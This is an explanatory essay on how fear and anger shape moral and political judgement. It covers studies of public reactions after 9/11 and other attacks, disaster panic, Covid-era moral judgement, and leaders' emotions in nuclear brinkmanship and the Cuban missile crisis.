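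Someone who cares less about both norms and consequences judges worse by both deontological and utilitarian standards, so we can call their judgement worse without deciding which theory is right. However, only the finding about norms is robust. Several studies found no link between psychopathy and sensitivity to consequences, and the average correlation corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation between people, compared with about 21 per cent for norms.

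These were also mostly questionnaire studies of students and paid online participants, not people with a clinical diagnosis, and they can't show that a lack of feeling caused the differences. In one American study, some participants judged what society would find acceptable instead of what they found acceptable themselves. The results suggested that the link with consequences came mainly from a different understanding of what society approves of, while the link with norms seemed to involve both that understanding and people's own standards.

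Psychopathy also involves more than an absence of fear and anger. The traits most closely tied to low sensitivity to norms were callousness, lack of remorse and a tendency to lie and manipulate. Impulsiveness was less closely tied to it. In four other American studies, people who reported more sympathetic concern for others were more sensitive to norms, but did not reliably differ in their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. An official who felt no fear of a second bomb but was troubled by the thought of twelve people in cells would therefore have little in common with someone who didn't care what happened to those people.

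## What the public feels and supports after attacks, epidemics and disasters

The official reports to ministers who answer to voters. Many of those voters heard about the bombing on the morning news and are angry or afraid too, and what they want will affect what the government asks her to do. Researchers have studied such reactions after real attacks and with invented news reports. These studies have an advantage over most laboratory work on emotion because the participants judged the same danger that had upset them.

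### Estimates of danger after September 11

Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues began the national experiment mentioned earlier nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, asking a large sample of Americans how they had reacted. They questioned the sample again that November. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports the results for 973 people aged 13 to 88.

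*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes how the researchers randomly assigned each person to anger, fear or sadness in November. Participants wrote about what made them most angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, then looked at a picture and listened to an audio clip. The anger group learned of celebrations in an Arab country, the fear group heard a warning about anthrax, and the sadness group heard about a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, of eight events happening within a year to themselves and to the average American. Five concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were ordinary risks, such as catching flu.

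Frightened participants gave higher estimates of risk than angry ones and planned more precautions. The fear material also included a warning about anthrax, which could have raised some estimates by itself. But that warning doesn't explain why frightened people were also more pessimistic about dying from causes unrelated to terrorism, as Carpenter (2003) reports in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*.

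The experiment had no calm group, so the difference could have come entirely from fear. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, people who were angrier to begin with were also more optimistic, which suggests that anger itself lowers estimates. But the less angry people may simply have been more frightened.

Both groups greatly overestimated the danger, and angry people were more accurate only because their estimates were lower. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam, 2003) reports that people, on average, put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack in the next year at 20 per cent, and the average American's at 48 per cent. Twenty per cent of the 285 million people then living in the United States is 57 million. The attacks had killed about 3,000 people. Even if they had harmed 30,000, 1,900 attacks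 of that size would have been needed in one year to harm 57 million.

The two averages are also inconsistent. In a representative sample, the average of everybody's own risk is the average American's risk, so both questions should have produced the same figure. The difference is an error regardless of what the terrorists did later. The typical person's error was probably smaller than the averages suggest, because most people gave low estimates of their own risk and a few very high estimates pulled up the average. Some people may also have written "50 per cent" to mean that they had no idea.

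The two emotions were also linked to support for different policies. Frightened people tended to favour conciliatory policies, such as better relations with the Muslim world, while angry people tended to favour deporting foreigners without valid visas. Carpenter reports that the difference remained after the researchers accounted for people's political views. Neither policy is a mistake in the way that the 48 per cent figure is, because people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how to treat foreigners.

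The link between anger and deportation may not be general either, since people can see deportation as a punishment or as a precaution. *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful* (Giner-Sorolla and Maitner, 2013) cites a survey in which Americans who were more afraid after September 11 gave more support to defensive measures such as expulsion, while angrier people supported aggressive action.

A preference is open to factual criticism when it depends on a belief about what a policy will achieve. In a later study, Fischhoff and his colleagues had people relive their emotions about the attacks. Fischhoff warned afterwards that citizens who let themselves become angry "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs" (Medical News Today, 2005). Reliving the emotions did not reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one had expected what happened. Fischhoff therefore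 advised people to judge past decisions from historical records instead of their memories. The same advice applies to people who review their own decisions once they are calm.

### Anger and the search for causes

Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006), in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, analysed what participants in the national experiment had written about their feelings. Of the 312 people who wrote about anger, 73.1 per cent named at least one cause of the attacks, compared with 33.3 per cent of the 334 who wrote about sadness. The two groups wrote equally long answers. Terrorists made up 76 per cent of the causes named, the American government 7 per cent and lax security 4 per cent.

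In earlier laboratory experiments, anger led people to blame individuals and sadness led them to blame circumstances. After September 11, the angry group blamed both more often than the sad group did. About 58 per cent of the angry group blamed people, compared with 29 per cent of the sad group, and 31 per cent of the angry group blamed circumstances, compared with 11 per cent of the sad group.

The question people were asked may explain this result better than the emotion does. People are usually angry about an attack because of what somebody did, and sad because of who died. Small and colleagues counted the causes people named when asked what made them angry or sad. The groups differed far less in their feelings than in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 8, the angry group averaged 5.40 for anger and the sad group 4.82. Among people who wrote about fear, 36.6 per cent named a cause, close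 to the figure for sadness. So something about the anger task made people think about causes, though not necessarily the anger itself.

### Feeling anxious and expecting an attack

Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, measured perceived threat and anxiety separately in a telephone survey of 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. About 86 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the United States, but only 30 per cent had felt frightened sometimes or very often. The two measures were related but far from identical, with a correlation of .57.

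The table shows the change in support for each policy, in percentage points, as each measure went from low to high while the other stayed the same. The figures are calculated for a white man with moderate politics who was average in other respects.

| What people supported | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Military action, even with significant American casualties | +21 | −14 |
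| President Bush's performance | +10 | −8 |
| An active American part in world affairs | +11 | −10 |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | +23 | +1* |
| Tighter visa restrictions | +19 | −5* |
| A national identity card | +24 | +9* |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | +16 | +7* |

*Not reliably different from zero.

People who saw a greater threat of another attack were more likely to support each measure, at home and abroad, including restrictions on civil liberties. More anxious people were more likely to oppose war, but anxiety had no reliable relation to support for domestic restrictions. Huddy and colleagues had thought it might increase that support, because surveillance is meant to protect people without provoking the enemy.

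The survey can't show that either reaction caused anyone's opinions. Respondents reported their feelings about both the attacks and the American response, so some may have been anxious because they already opposed the war. Huddy and colleagues checked this a year later by asking some of the same people about their feelings towards anti-American terrorists only. Anxiety was still associated with opposition to a war, this time in Iraq. The lack of an anger measure in the main analysis is a more serious gap. People who expected another attack may also have been furious about the last one, so anger may explain some of the effect attributed to perceived threat in the table.

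Anxious people also watched slightly more television news but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden. People with high anxiety were 17 percentage points less likely than people with low anxiety to answer at least three of four factual questions correctly. This is a clearer sign of worse thinking than anything in the table, since wanting an identity card may reflect a greater concern for safety, and people who expect another attack have a reason to want precautions. But people who perceived more threat also had more negative stereotypes of Arabs, and fear of al-Qaeda is not evidence about the honesty of Arabs in general.

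### Wayne's experiment on retaliation

If a researcher shows people a report of an attack and finds that the angrier readers want retaliation, anger may have made them want it, or hawkish people may both anger easily and like retaliation. Wayne addressed this problem with a parallel-encouragement design, in which the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads and then randomly assigns which emotion to encourage. This is called encouragement because an experimenter can prompt anger but can't guarantee it.

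In March 2021, participants read either a non-political story or one of four reports of an attack that had killed at least two Americans and wounded dozens the day before. The victims were shoppers at a mall or troops at a base, and the attackers were jihadists or white nationalists. Some participants then wrote down their thoughts about the story, while others did the writing tasks described earlier, which encouraged anger, fear or reassurance. The five stories and four kinds of writing made 20 groups. Everyone then said how much they supported retaliation or conciliation, and what retaliation would be for, such as punishing the attackers or making them unable to attack again.

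Among people who read about an attack without an emotional prompt, 62 per cent reported more anger than fear and 18 per cent reported more fear than anger. The news reports raised anger but not fear. Contrary to Wayne's predictions, the reports alone raised support for retaliation only marginally and had no reliable effect on the wish to punish.

Encouraging either fear or anger increased support for retaliation. The evidence for anger is weaker, because its effect was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p = .079). Neither emotion changed support for conciliation.

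The two emotions seemed to work through different motives. Anger reliably increased support for retaliation as punishment, by 0.137 on Wayne's measure. Fear strengthened the wish to stop the attackers from striking again, but its effect on support for punishment, an increase of 0.056, was not reliable. The paper's abstract emphasises anger's effect on punishment, but the difference between the two effects is not reliable either. A gap that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time if anger and fear had the same effect. The anger task also made people more afraid, which may have made the two emotions harder to compare. The experiment gives good evidence that anger makes people want punishment, but weaker evidence that fear does not.

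What could change someone's mind about a policy depends on why they support it. A frightened voter who supports air strikes for safety should stop supporting them if she learns that they will provoke more attacks. An angry voter may still support them because she thinks the attackers deserve to be punished. Her view is an error only if her wish to punish has led her to believe that the strikes will also make her safer, or if the strikes will hit people who attacked nobody.

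Wayne also found that Republicans were less angry and less punitive than Democrats after attacks by white nationalists, but angrier and more punitive after attacks by jihadists. Treating the two kinds of attacker differently is inconsistent for a voter who believes that all murderers deserve the same punishment, though other people can have reasons for it, for instance if one group is more likely to strike again. When Wayne made everyone angry, the statistic for this partisan pattern shrank from −0.72 to −0.33. Democrats became harsher towards jihadists, and Republicans came to treat white nationalists much as they treated jihadists. Anger may therefore have improved some people's judgements by making them more consistent, but it also made them harsher. Wayne had preregistered a somewhat different version of this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

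To see whether anger also predominates after real attacks, Wayne analysed 922,217 tweets from the weeks following 16 deadly attacks in the United States. Software counted words from two lists, one associated with anger and the other with anxiety. Angry words were more common after nine attacks and anxious words after four. Such counts are crude, because the result depends on how many words each list contains, and somebody who writes "kill" may only be describing what happened.

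Wayne found that fear increases support for retaliation, while Huddy and colleagues found that anxious respondents were less willing to go to war. These findings may not conflict, because the studies asked different questions. A war with significant casualties puts Americans in danger, while retaliation against a small group of attackers may look like a way to remove a danger. Fear may also depend on how strong the enemy seems. When Giner-Sorolla and Maitner described terrorist groups to people, a group's injustice raised anger and its power raised fear. In their American sample, angrier people were less willing to negotiate and more frightened people were more willing.

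### How far the political effects of anger spread

A whole country's anger, like that of the official who quarrelled with her landlord, might spread to unrelated matters. After September 11, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose by 39 points to 90 per cent, and commentators have often said that terrorism moves people to the right in general.

Eadeh and Lambert (2025) tested this in three experiments with 2,395 participants in all, reported in *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes the designs. In one experiment, people read about either a terrorist attack or food intolerance, then rated a politician who favoured a military or a diplomatic response. In another, they read about terrorism as a matter of justice, terrorism as a matter of security, or something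 unrelated. In the third, they wrote about what made them angry about terrorism, what made them afraid about it, or an unrelated topic.

Anger was the main emotion associated with a shift to conservative views, but the shift was narrow. Anger about terrorism increased support for aggressive military policies towards Islamists but did not change opinions on abortion, big business or Mexicans. Anger also does not always favour conservatives. Eadeh's earlier research found that threats to health care or the environment moved people towards liberal policies on those issues, where voters tend to trust liberals more. SPSP's *Do Threatening Events Increase Support for Liberal or Conservative Viewpoints?* reports the same general pattern.

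This is more reassuring than Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, in which anger at a bully predicted harshness towards a parking attendant. The results may differ because most Americans made up their minds about abortion long ago, while nobody had an opinion about the attendant before reading about him. The twelve people on the official's list are strangers to the public, so anger could affect opinions about them more easily than opinions about taxes. Eadeh and Lambert also give fear a smaller role than Wayne does, and the effect of fear on what the public supports remains unsettled.

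Votes are harder to change than survey answers. In *Fear, Anger, and Voting for the Far Right*, on the aftermath of the November 2015 Paris attacks, Vasilopoulos, Marcus and colleagues (2019) argued that support for the far right rests more on anger than on anxiety. But *Jihadist terrorist attacks and far right party preferences*, which covers four European countries including France, Germany and Sweden, found no significant effect of attacks on support for far-right parties. Both could be right, since angry people may be more likely to vote for the far right even if an attack does not create many new far-right voters.

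### Driving instead of flying

Attacks also change what people do. Many Americans stopped flying after September 11. Passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than in October 2000, and 12 per cent fewer in December than a year earlier.

In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argues that some of these people drove instead and that about 1,600 died as a result. He attributes this to dread risk, an unlikely event that would kill many people at once. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1 per cent a year. In the three months after the attacks it was 5.2 per cent higher than a year before, and the rise disappeared after about twelve months.

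Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each of those twelve months with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. He subtracted nine crashes a month from the excess, because 2001 had been slightly above that average even before September. This left 317 extra crashes from October to December and 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 altogether. Fatal crashes killed 1.06 people each on average, which gives 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

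Estimates of the extra road deaths after 9/11 depend on the comparison used. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reported that Gigerenzer's first analysis gave a total of 353 for the last three months of 2001. Economists who allowed for weather, road conditions and longer trends estimated 327 a month for the same period, and possibly 2,300 in all.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes how the psychologist Alexander Rothman and his colleagues examined whether the effect depended on how close people lived to the attacks. They found that road deaths had risen only in the Northeast, and argued that stress had made people drive badly. Road deaths can rise after attacks even when nobody gives up flying. In Israel, they rose by 69 per cent three days after attacks that had killed more than ten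 people, according to Discover's *Terrorism linked to traffic accidents*.

State-by-state figures support both explanations. In the last three months of 2001, people drove an average of 27 miles a month more than a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 10 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving increased most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant, and road deaths rose where driving did, including in the Midwest. But deaths per mile driven also rose, by 4 per cent nationally and 11 per cent in the Northeast, which extra driving alone would not cause.

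How people travelled after attacks depended on opportunity as well as fear. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made an attack less shocking.

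People who drove in order to be safe were clearly mistaken. By Gigerenzer's figures, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a non-stop flight, so a family that drove 600 miles instead of flying accepted about 50 times the usual risk of the flight. Flying would have had to become about 50 times more dangerous for driving to be as safe. Some people had other reasons to drive. New security checks had made flying slower, and a person who would spend a flight in terror may reasonably accept some extra danger to avoid it. Nobody knows how many of those who died had understood how much extra danger they were accepting.

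### Panic among the public and among officials

Sociologists who have studied disasters since the 1950s, among them Enrico Quarantelli, have found that mass panic is rare, although films and some emergency plans assume that frightened crowds lose control. They define panic as fleeing in a way that involves losing control of oneself and no longer caring what happens to others. Running out of a burning building doesn't count by itself, since it is sensible.

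In the World Trade Center, more than 99 per cent of the people below the floors the planes hit got out alive, most of them by walking down crowded stairs. After the bombings of London's transport system in July 2005, the psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher collected survivors' accounts and found many descriptions of strangers helping one another and few of selfish behaviour. Such accounts probably overstate somewhat how well people behaved, because hardly anyone volunteers that they pushed past the injured. But they fit the experimental finding that people respond more generously after going through something together.

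Some sociologists think that officials are more prone to panic than the public. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess describe how people in authority may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Hurricane Katrina is a common example. In 2005, while thousands of people were still stranded in New Orleans, the mayor ordered police officers to switch from search and rescue to dealing with looting. Reports of widespread murder among evacuees helped make the city seem out of control, but most turned out to be false.

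Nobody measured the mayor's fear, so "panic" may be the wrong word for what happened. He could have given the same order calmly if he believed the reports. His decision reflected a factual error about how people behave in disasters, and it looks much worse once that error is corrected. The official could make a similar error. If she keeps quiet about a possible second bomb because she expects a stampede, commuters who would have stayed at home will go to the station.

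### Moral judgement during Covid-19

The 2020 pandemic frightened people for months. It also made some sacrificial dilemmas real, because hospitals that ran short of ventilators had to decide whom to treat. If prolonged fear changes how people weigh lives against rules, their answers to moral dilemmas should have changed during the pandemic.

*Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19* (2022), by Markus Kneer and Ivar Hannikainen, examines whether the pandemic changed people's moral attitudes. Its three studies, with about 2,300 participants, found strong support for giving scarce treatment to the patients who would benefit most, but no shift in moral attitudes from their level before the pandemic. Participants were more willing to put the number of lives first in medical cases than in invented cases with the same structure, which Kneer and Hannikainen attribute to the medical cases being more realistic.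 The results do not rule out an effect of fear on particular people, because the average could stay the same if individuals changed in opposite directions.

In *Disease and Disapproval* (2021), Robert Henderson and Simone Schnall found that people who worried more about catching Covid-19 judged wrongdoing more harshly, even when it had nothing to do with infection, such as unfairness or disloyalty. They surveyed 913 people in the United States between March and May 2020. If the worry caused the harshness, it was an error by the test of relevance, because a virus is no reason to think worse of a disloyal friend. But the survey cannot show that it did, because people who worry a lot about disease may have judged others just as harshly before the pandemic.

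## How leaders decide in international crises

Public anger and fear put political pressure on leaders, but leaders also have feelings themselves. In an international crisis, one person may decide whether to bomb another country or risk nuclear war. Most of the experiments described so far tested students, paid online participants or samples of the public. Their results are a guide to such decisions only if powerful people react in much the same way.

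### Whether officials differ from everyone else

Leaders are usually older than the students studied in laboratory experiments, and more of them are men. They have more practice at bargaining and may have been through a crisis before. But the way people reach high office may select for bad judgement. In a 2023 article, the main recent work on emotion in nuclear crises, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that narcissism is more common among leaders than in other groups, and that narcissists exaggerate how much they control events.

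The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups differed less in how they made decisions than political scientists usually assume, and many of the gaps in their political opinions came from demographic differences rather than expertise. This gives some reason to apply findings about ordinary citizens to officials. Differences between men and women may also matter for leaders as a group. If anger unrelated to a decision makes men in particular take more risks, as Ferrer and colleagues found, the average effect across both sexes understates the effect on a cabinet made up mostly of men.

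Officials share some of the same faults of judgement as other people. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Friedman of 2,000 national security officials as evidence of overconfidence, meaning more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In an experiment with senior political and military leaders, Jonathan Renshon found that losing status made them more likely to put further money into a failing investment, although a sense of power protected them against this. Neither study made officials afraid or angry and then asked them for a moral judgement. Evidence on how these emotions affect leaders' moral judgements comes mainly from history, where researchers cannot assign some leaders to be calm for comparison.

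### Schelling's threat

If a war would destroy two nuclear-armed states, neither can easily convince the other that it would start one on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose a nuclear war may still choose to run a small risk of one, for instance by sending warships close to the enemy's. Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together at the top of a cliff. A climber who can't credibly threaten to jump can still frighten the other by dancing near the edge.

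Suppose a leader gains V if he stands firm and the crisis ends peacefully, loses L if it ends in war, and gets nothing if he gives in. If p is the risk of war, standing firm is worth (1 − p)V − pL, so he should stand firm as long as

p < V / (V + L).

A leader who thinks war is 99 times as bad as winning the dispute is good will accept a risk of war of up to 1 per cent. One who thinks it is 19 times as bad will accept up to 5 per cent. If the risk rises to 3 per cent, the first leader should give in. The second then gets his way, even though he was never willing to start a war. Political scientists call this contest brinkmanship.

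Schelling said that the uncertainty had to come from outside the threatener's control, such as from an accident or a third party. Pauly and McDermott point out that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. If two aircraft collide, or even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, somebody still has to decide how to respond. A purely rational leader would stop there, and an opponent who knew this would have little to fear from the accident. But people who are humiliated, frightened or furious don't always stop. On their account, emotion supplies some of the chance that Schelling's threat depends on, and leaders can be dangerous to one another even while they still control their weapons.

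### Accidents, tempers and disobedient commanders

They describe three ways this can happen. The first begins with an accident. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988. Neither incident led to a war between the countries involved, which fits the claim that leaders still have a choice after an accident. Leaders can also deliberately make accidents more likely. In October 1969, President Richard Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping to get concessions over Vietnam. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that an official report called the operation unsafe.

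In the second, a leader loses control of himself, or seems to. Nixon's flights were part of what he called his madman theory. He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, but it didn't work. A North Vietnamese official later explained that Nixon was withdrawing his troops, so his stick was getting smaller. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. This failure is weak evidence about the effects of real anger, because neither government believed the performance.

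Pauly and McDermott also give cases of anger they consider real. Alexander the Great was so enraged by the length of the siege of Tyre in 332 BC that he let his soldiers take revenge on the survivors. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Dobrynin told the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that people in Moscow had "become so angry, they want troops" in the Middle East. This may have been true, but an ambassador has good reason to describe his leaders as angry whether they are or not, since anger makes a threat more believable.

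In the third, other people escalate without the leader's approval. In September 1944, the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris, who commanded its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris went on bombing cities, and only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage in October was for oil targets. In 1576, Spanish soldiers whose bankrupt king had not paid them pillaged Antwerp. The massacre so enraged people across the Low Countries that they united against Spain despite their divisions, undoing a decade of Spanish strategy. A loss of control over others doesn't always involve emotion. The soldiers at Antwerp were angry, but Harris may simply have thought that bombing cities was the better plan.

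These cases make the argument plausible but don't show how often emotion has this effect. Pauly and McDermott picked them as illustrations, and there is no matching list of leaders who were just as angry and held back. Many of the cases also come from before 1945, when there were no nuclear weapons and a leader who lost his temper could not bring about his own country's destruction within hours.

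The psychological part of the argument is less secure than it looks. It relies on Lerner and Keltner's finding that anger makes people play down risks and fear makes them cautious, which later studies have only partly supported. Pauly and McDermott's own predictions also vary. In their main article, they write that frightened people avoid risks, but their shorter piece, *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), says that both fear and anger can lead leaders to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Both statements could be true of different leaders, but a theory that allows for either is hard to test against any one crisis.

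### Objections from other political scientists

Three scholars responded in a roundtable, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). Joshua Rovner doubts that emotion gives a leader any advantage. To get his way by threats, a leader has to persuade his opponent both that refusing will bring an attack and that complying will prevent one. A leader who can't control his temper has trouble persuading an opponent of the second. Leaders also tend to think their enemies are more united and disciplined than they are, so they are likely to read an accident as a deliberate act. Pauly and McDermott reply that they agree in principle, but the overall effect is still unclear.

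Rovner also points to eight decades without a nuclear war. Leaders who were quite aggressive with ordinary weapons became cautious when they considered nuclear ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do. Rovner suggests that a special fear of these weapons has kept leaders from using them.

There have been too few nuclear crises to establish how dangerous they are. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott count about twenty, depending on the definition. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all twenty without one would have been 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. At 10 per cent per crisis, it would still have been 12 per cent. So the absence of nuclear war is good evidence against a very high risk in each crisis, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

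Marika Landau-Wells argues that brinkmanship depends on what the opponent believes. A leader whose rage nobody notices gains no advantage from it and is only more dangerous. She adds, citing earlier work by McDermott and others, that emotion may also keep the peace. Retaliating after a nuclear attack might do nothing for a ruined country, but everyone expects the survivors to want revenge, and this expectation helps deter the attack. The desire for payback that Nussbaum thinks morally suspect may therefore have prevented wars.

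Janice Gross Stein wants Pauly and McDermott's theory to specify which emotion leads to which action, and when. Panic at a sudden defeat, for example, might make a leader negotiate or escalate. She also warns that leaders may not know what they will do until they do it. Pauly and McDermott accept that these links need work, and suggest experiments that induce a mood and test whether fear leads to submission and anger to escalation. Until someone runs those experiments, their account is better at explaining a leader's behaviour afterwards than at predicting it.

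Jacques Hymans, who introduced the roundtable, draws a more directly moral point from the work of the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Trachtenberg found little evidence for the common belief that European governments lost control of events in July 1914 and stumbled into the First World War. He argues that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent the war rather than losing control. Other scholars dispute this. If Trachtenberg is right, the common belief excuses Bethmann Hollweg for a choice he made, and later leaders who expect the same excuse have less reason to be careful.

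### When clear thinking leads to war

Thinking clearly may make a leader more likely to start a war in what political scientists call a commitment problem. One side is growing stronger and can't bind itself not to use its strength later, so the weakening side may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both years' wealth, and fighting costs each side 20 units. One state is declining, and would win 80 per cent of the time this year but only 30 per cent next year.

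| What the declining state does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 |
| Accepts everything this year, then bargains from weakness | 100 + (0.3 × 100 − 20) = 110 |

Next year the rising state will offer only 10, because that is all the declining state could get by fighting then. So the declining state does better by fighting now, even if the rising state offers it all 100 this year. War still destroys 40 units that the two could have shared. If the rising state could make a binding promise to hand over 50 next year, peace would be worth 150 to the declining state, and it would not fight.

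A declining state has to think ahead to when it will be weaker and reason back to what it should do now. In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) tested whether emotion interferes with that reasoning. They ran two laboratory experiments on how people react when bargaining power shifts. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a sign of emotional arousal.

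People rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become stronger, as the theory predicts. But when the shift in power was large, arousal disrupted their ability to think ahead. Renshon and colleagues conclude that emotionally aroused people are less prone to commitment problems. In the example, someone who thinks only about this year would compare an offer with 0.8 × 100 − 20, or 60. She would accept 65 and have peace, then find next year that she can get only 10 more.

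This person's judgement is impaired in the sense that her choices don't serve her own aims, because she ends up with 75 units when she could have expected 140. But nobody dies in a war, and the two sides together have 200 units instead of 160. Anyone judging the result morally may therefore prefer it to what would have happened if she had thought more clearly.

The finding needs to be interpreted cautiously because skin conductance shows how aroused someone is but can't distinguish fear from anger or excitement. People who react strongly to a shift in power may also differ from others in how well they reason. And a person who gains or loses a little in a laboratory is in a very different situation from a president who expects his country to be defeated in ten years.

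In the second experiment, which used a similar game, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) imitated the institutions that states use to make promises binding, and found that they worked for individuals too. There were fewer preventive wars when the rising side could commit itself, when the shift in power was smaller, when players could communicate, and when they dealt with each other repeatedly. Like arousal, a binding promise can prevent this kind of war, but it does so without leaving one side worse off.

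### Leaders with few people to stop them

McDermott is most worried about personalist regimes, in which power rests with one leader instead of institutions. An elected leader usually has to persuade a cabinet or a legislature, but a personalist leader doesn't. He also tends to surround himself with loyal people who may be afraid to tell him he is wrong. His own habits of mind therefore have more effect on what the state does. McDermott expects the number of such leaders with nuclear weapons to grow.

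She thinks overconfidence is one of the most dangerous faults in leaders. She contrasts them with weather forecasters, who get the regular practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good intuition requires. No leader gets such practice with nuclear crises. A leader who has risen to the top by trusting his instincts has also had years of apparent proof that they are good.

In the prominence effect, people facing a hard choice put their most important goal first and give the others little weight. For a leader, that goal is usually national security. A small gain in security may then outweigh a very large number of foreign deaths, even though the leader would say that those lives matter a great deal. Pauly and McDermott connect this with psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Because numbing is a lack of feeling, calming a leader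 down would not cure it.

McDermott argues that people under time pressure rely on feelings more than facts, and that hypersonic missiles and military uses of AI will leave leaders even less time. The experiments on haste described earlier found no consistent effect on moral choices. But haste can do harm in a nuclear crisis even if emotion plays no part, because leaders have less time to find out whether a warning is false.

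Suppose a radar reports 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one. If a leader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack today and the alarm goes off, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01),

or about 9 per cent. If fear has raised his starting estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm makes an attack 50 per cent likely. Nothing is wrong with his reasoning in either case. A modest change in how dangerous the day seemed has turned a probable false alarm into an even chance of an attack, and he may have only minutes to check it. An overconfident leader may do worse by ignoring the starting estimate altogether and taking the alarm as near proof.

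Fear may also help. McDermott notes that as people who remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki die, the images of destruction become a weaker emotional safeguard. Like Rovner, she treats fear of nuclear weapons as a reason leaders have not used them. Most of her argument applies findings about people in general to leaders whom nobody has tested, so it is more useful for identifying dangers than for estimating their size.

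### Thirteen days in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He secretly taped many of the meetings that followed, so historians can compare the participants' memoirs with what they said at the time. On the first day, they mostly discussed how much to bomb. Kennedy said "we're going to take out these missiles". His brother Robert, the attorney general, asked whether the United States might find a pretext for an invasion, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American warship whose destruction in Havana harbour had led to war with Spain in 1898.

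The group's view changed over the next few days for several reasons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had suggested a naval blockade, which gave them an option between bombing and merely protesting. New photographs showed more missile sites. The military would not promise that an air strike would destroy every missile, and the Soviets might fire any that were left.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, also made a moral argument that bombing Cuba without warning would be like the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy supported him. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was false, because the United States had publicly warned Moscow not to put such missiles in Cuba. Americans had condemned Pearl Harbor for twenty years, and Ball was asking them to apply the same standard to themselves. His objection was to surprise more than to killing,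 so a warning would have met it, but would also have given the Soviet crews time to hide their missiles or prepare to fire them.

Kennedy chose a blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on 22 October. He had both moral and military reasons for it, so the tapes can't show that the moral argument decided the matter.

The most dangerous day was probably 27 October. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. As Pauly and McDermott note, the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, because standard procedures for a nuclear alert required them. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American plane, but he held back. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the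 missiles from Cuba. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Pauly and McDermott present the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to risk escalation. Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey complicates that reading, since he also gave something up to end the crisis. Both leaders seem to have decided that the risk was too high.

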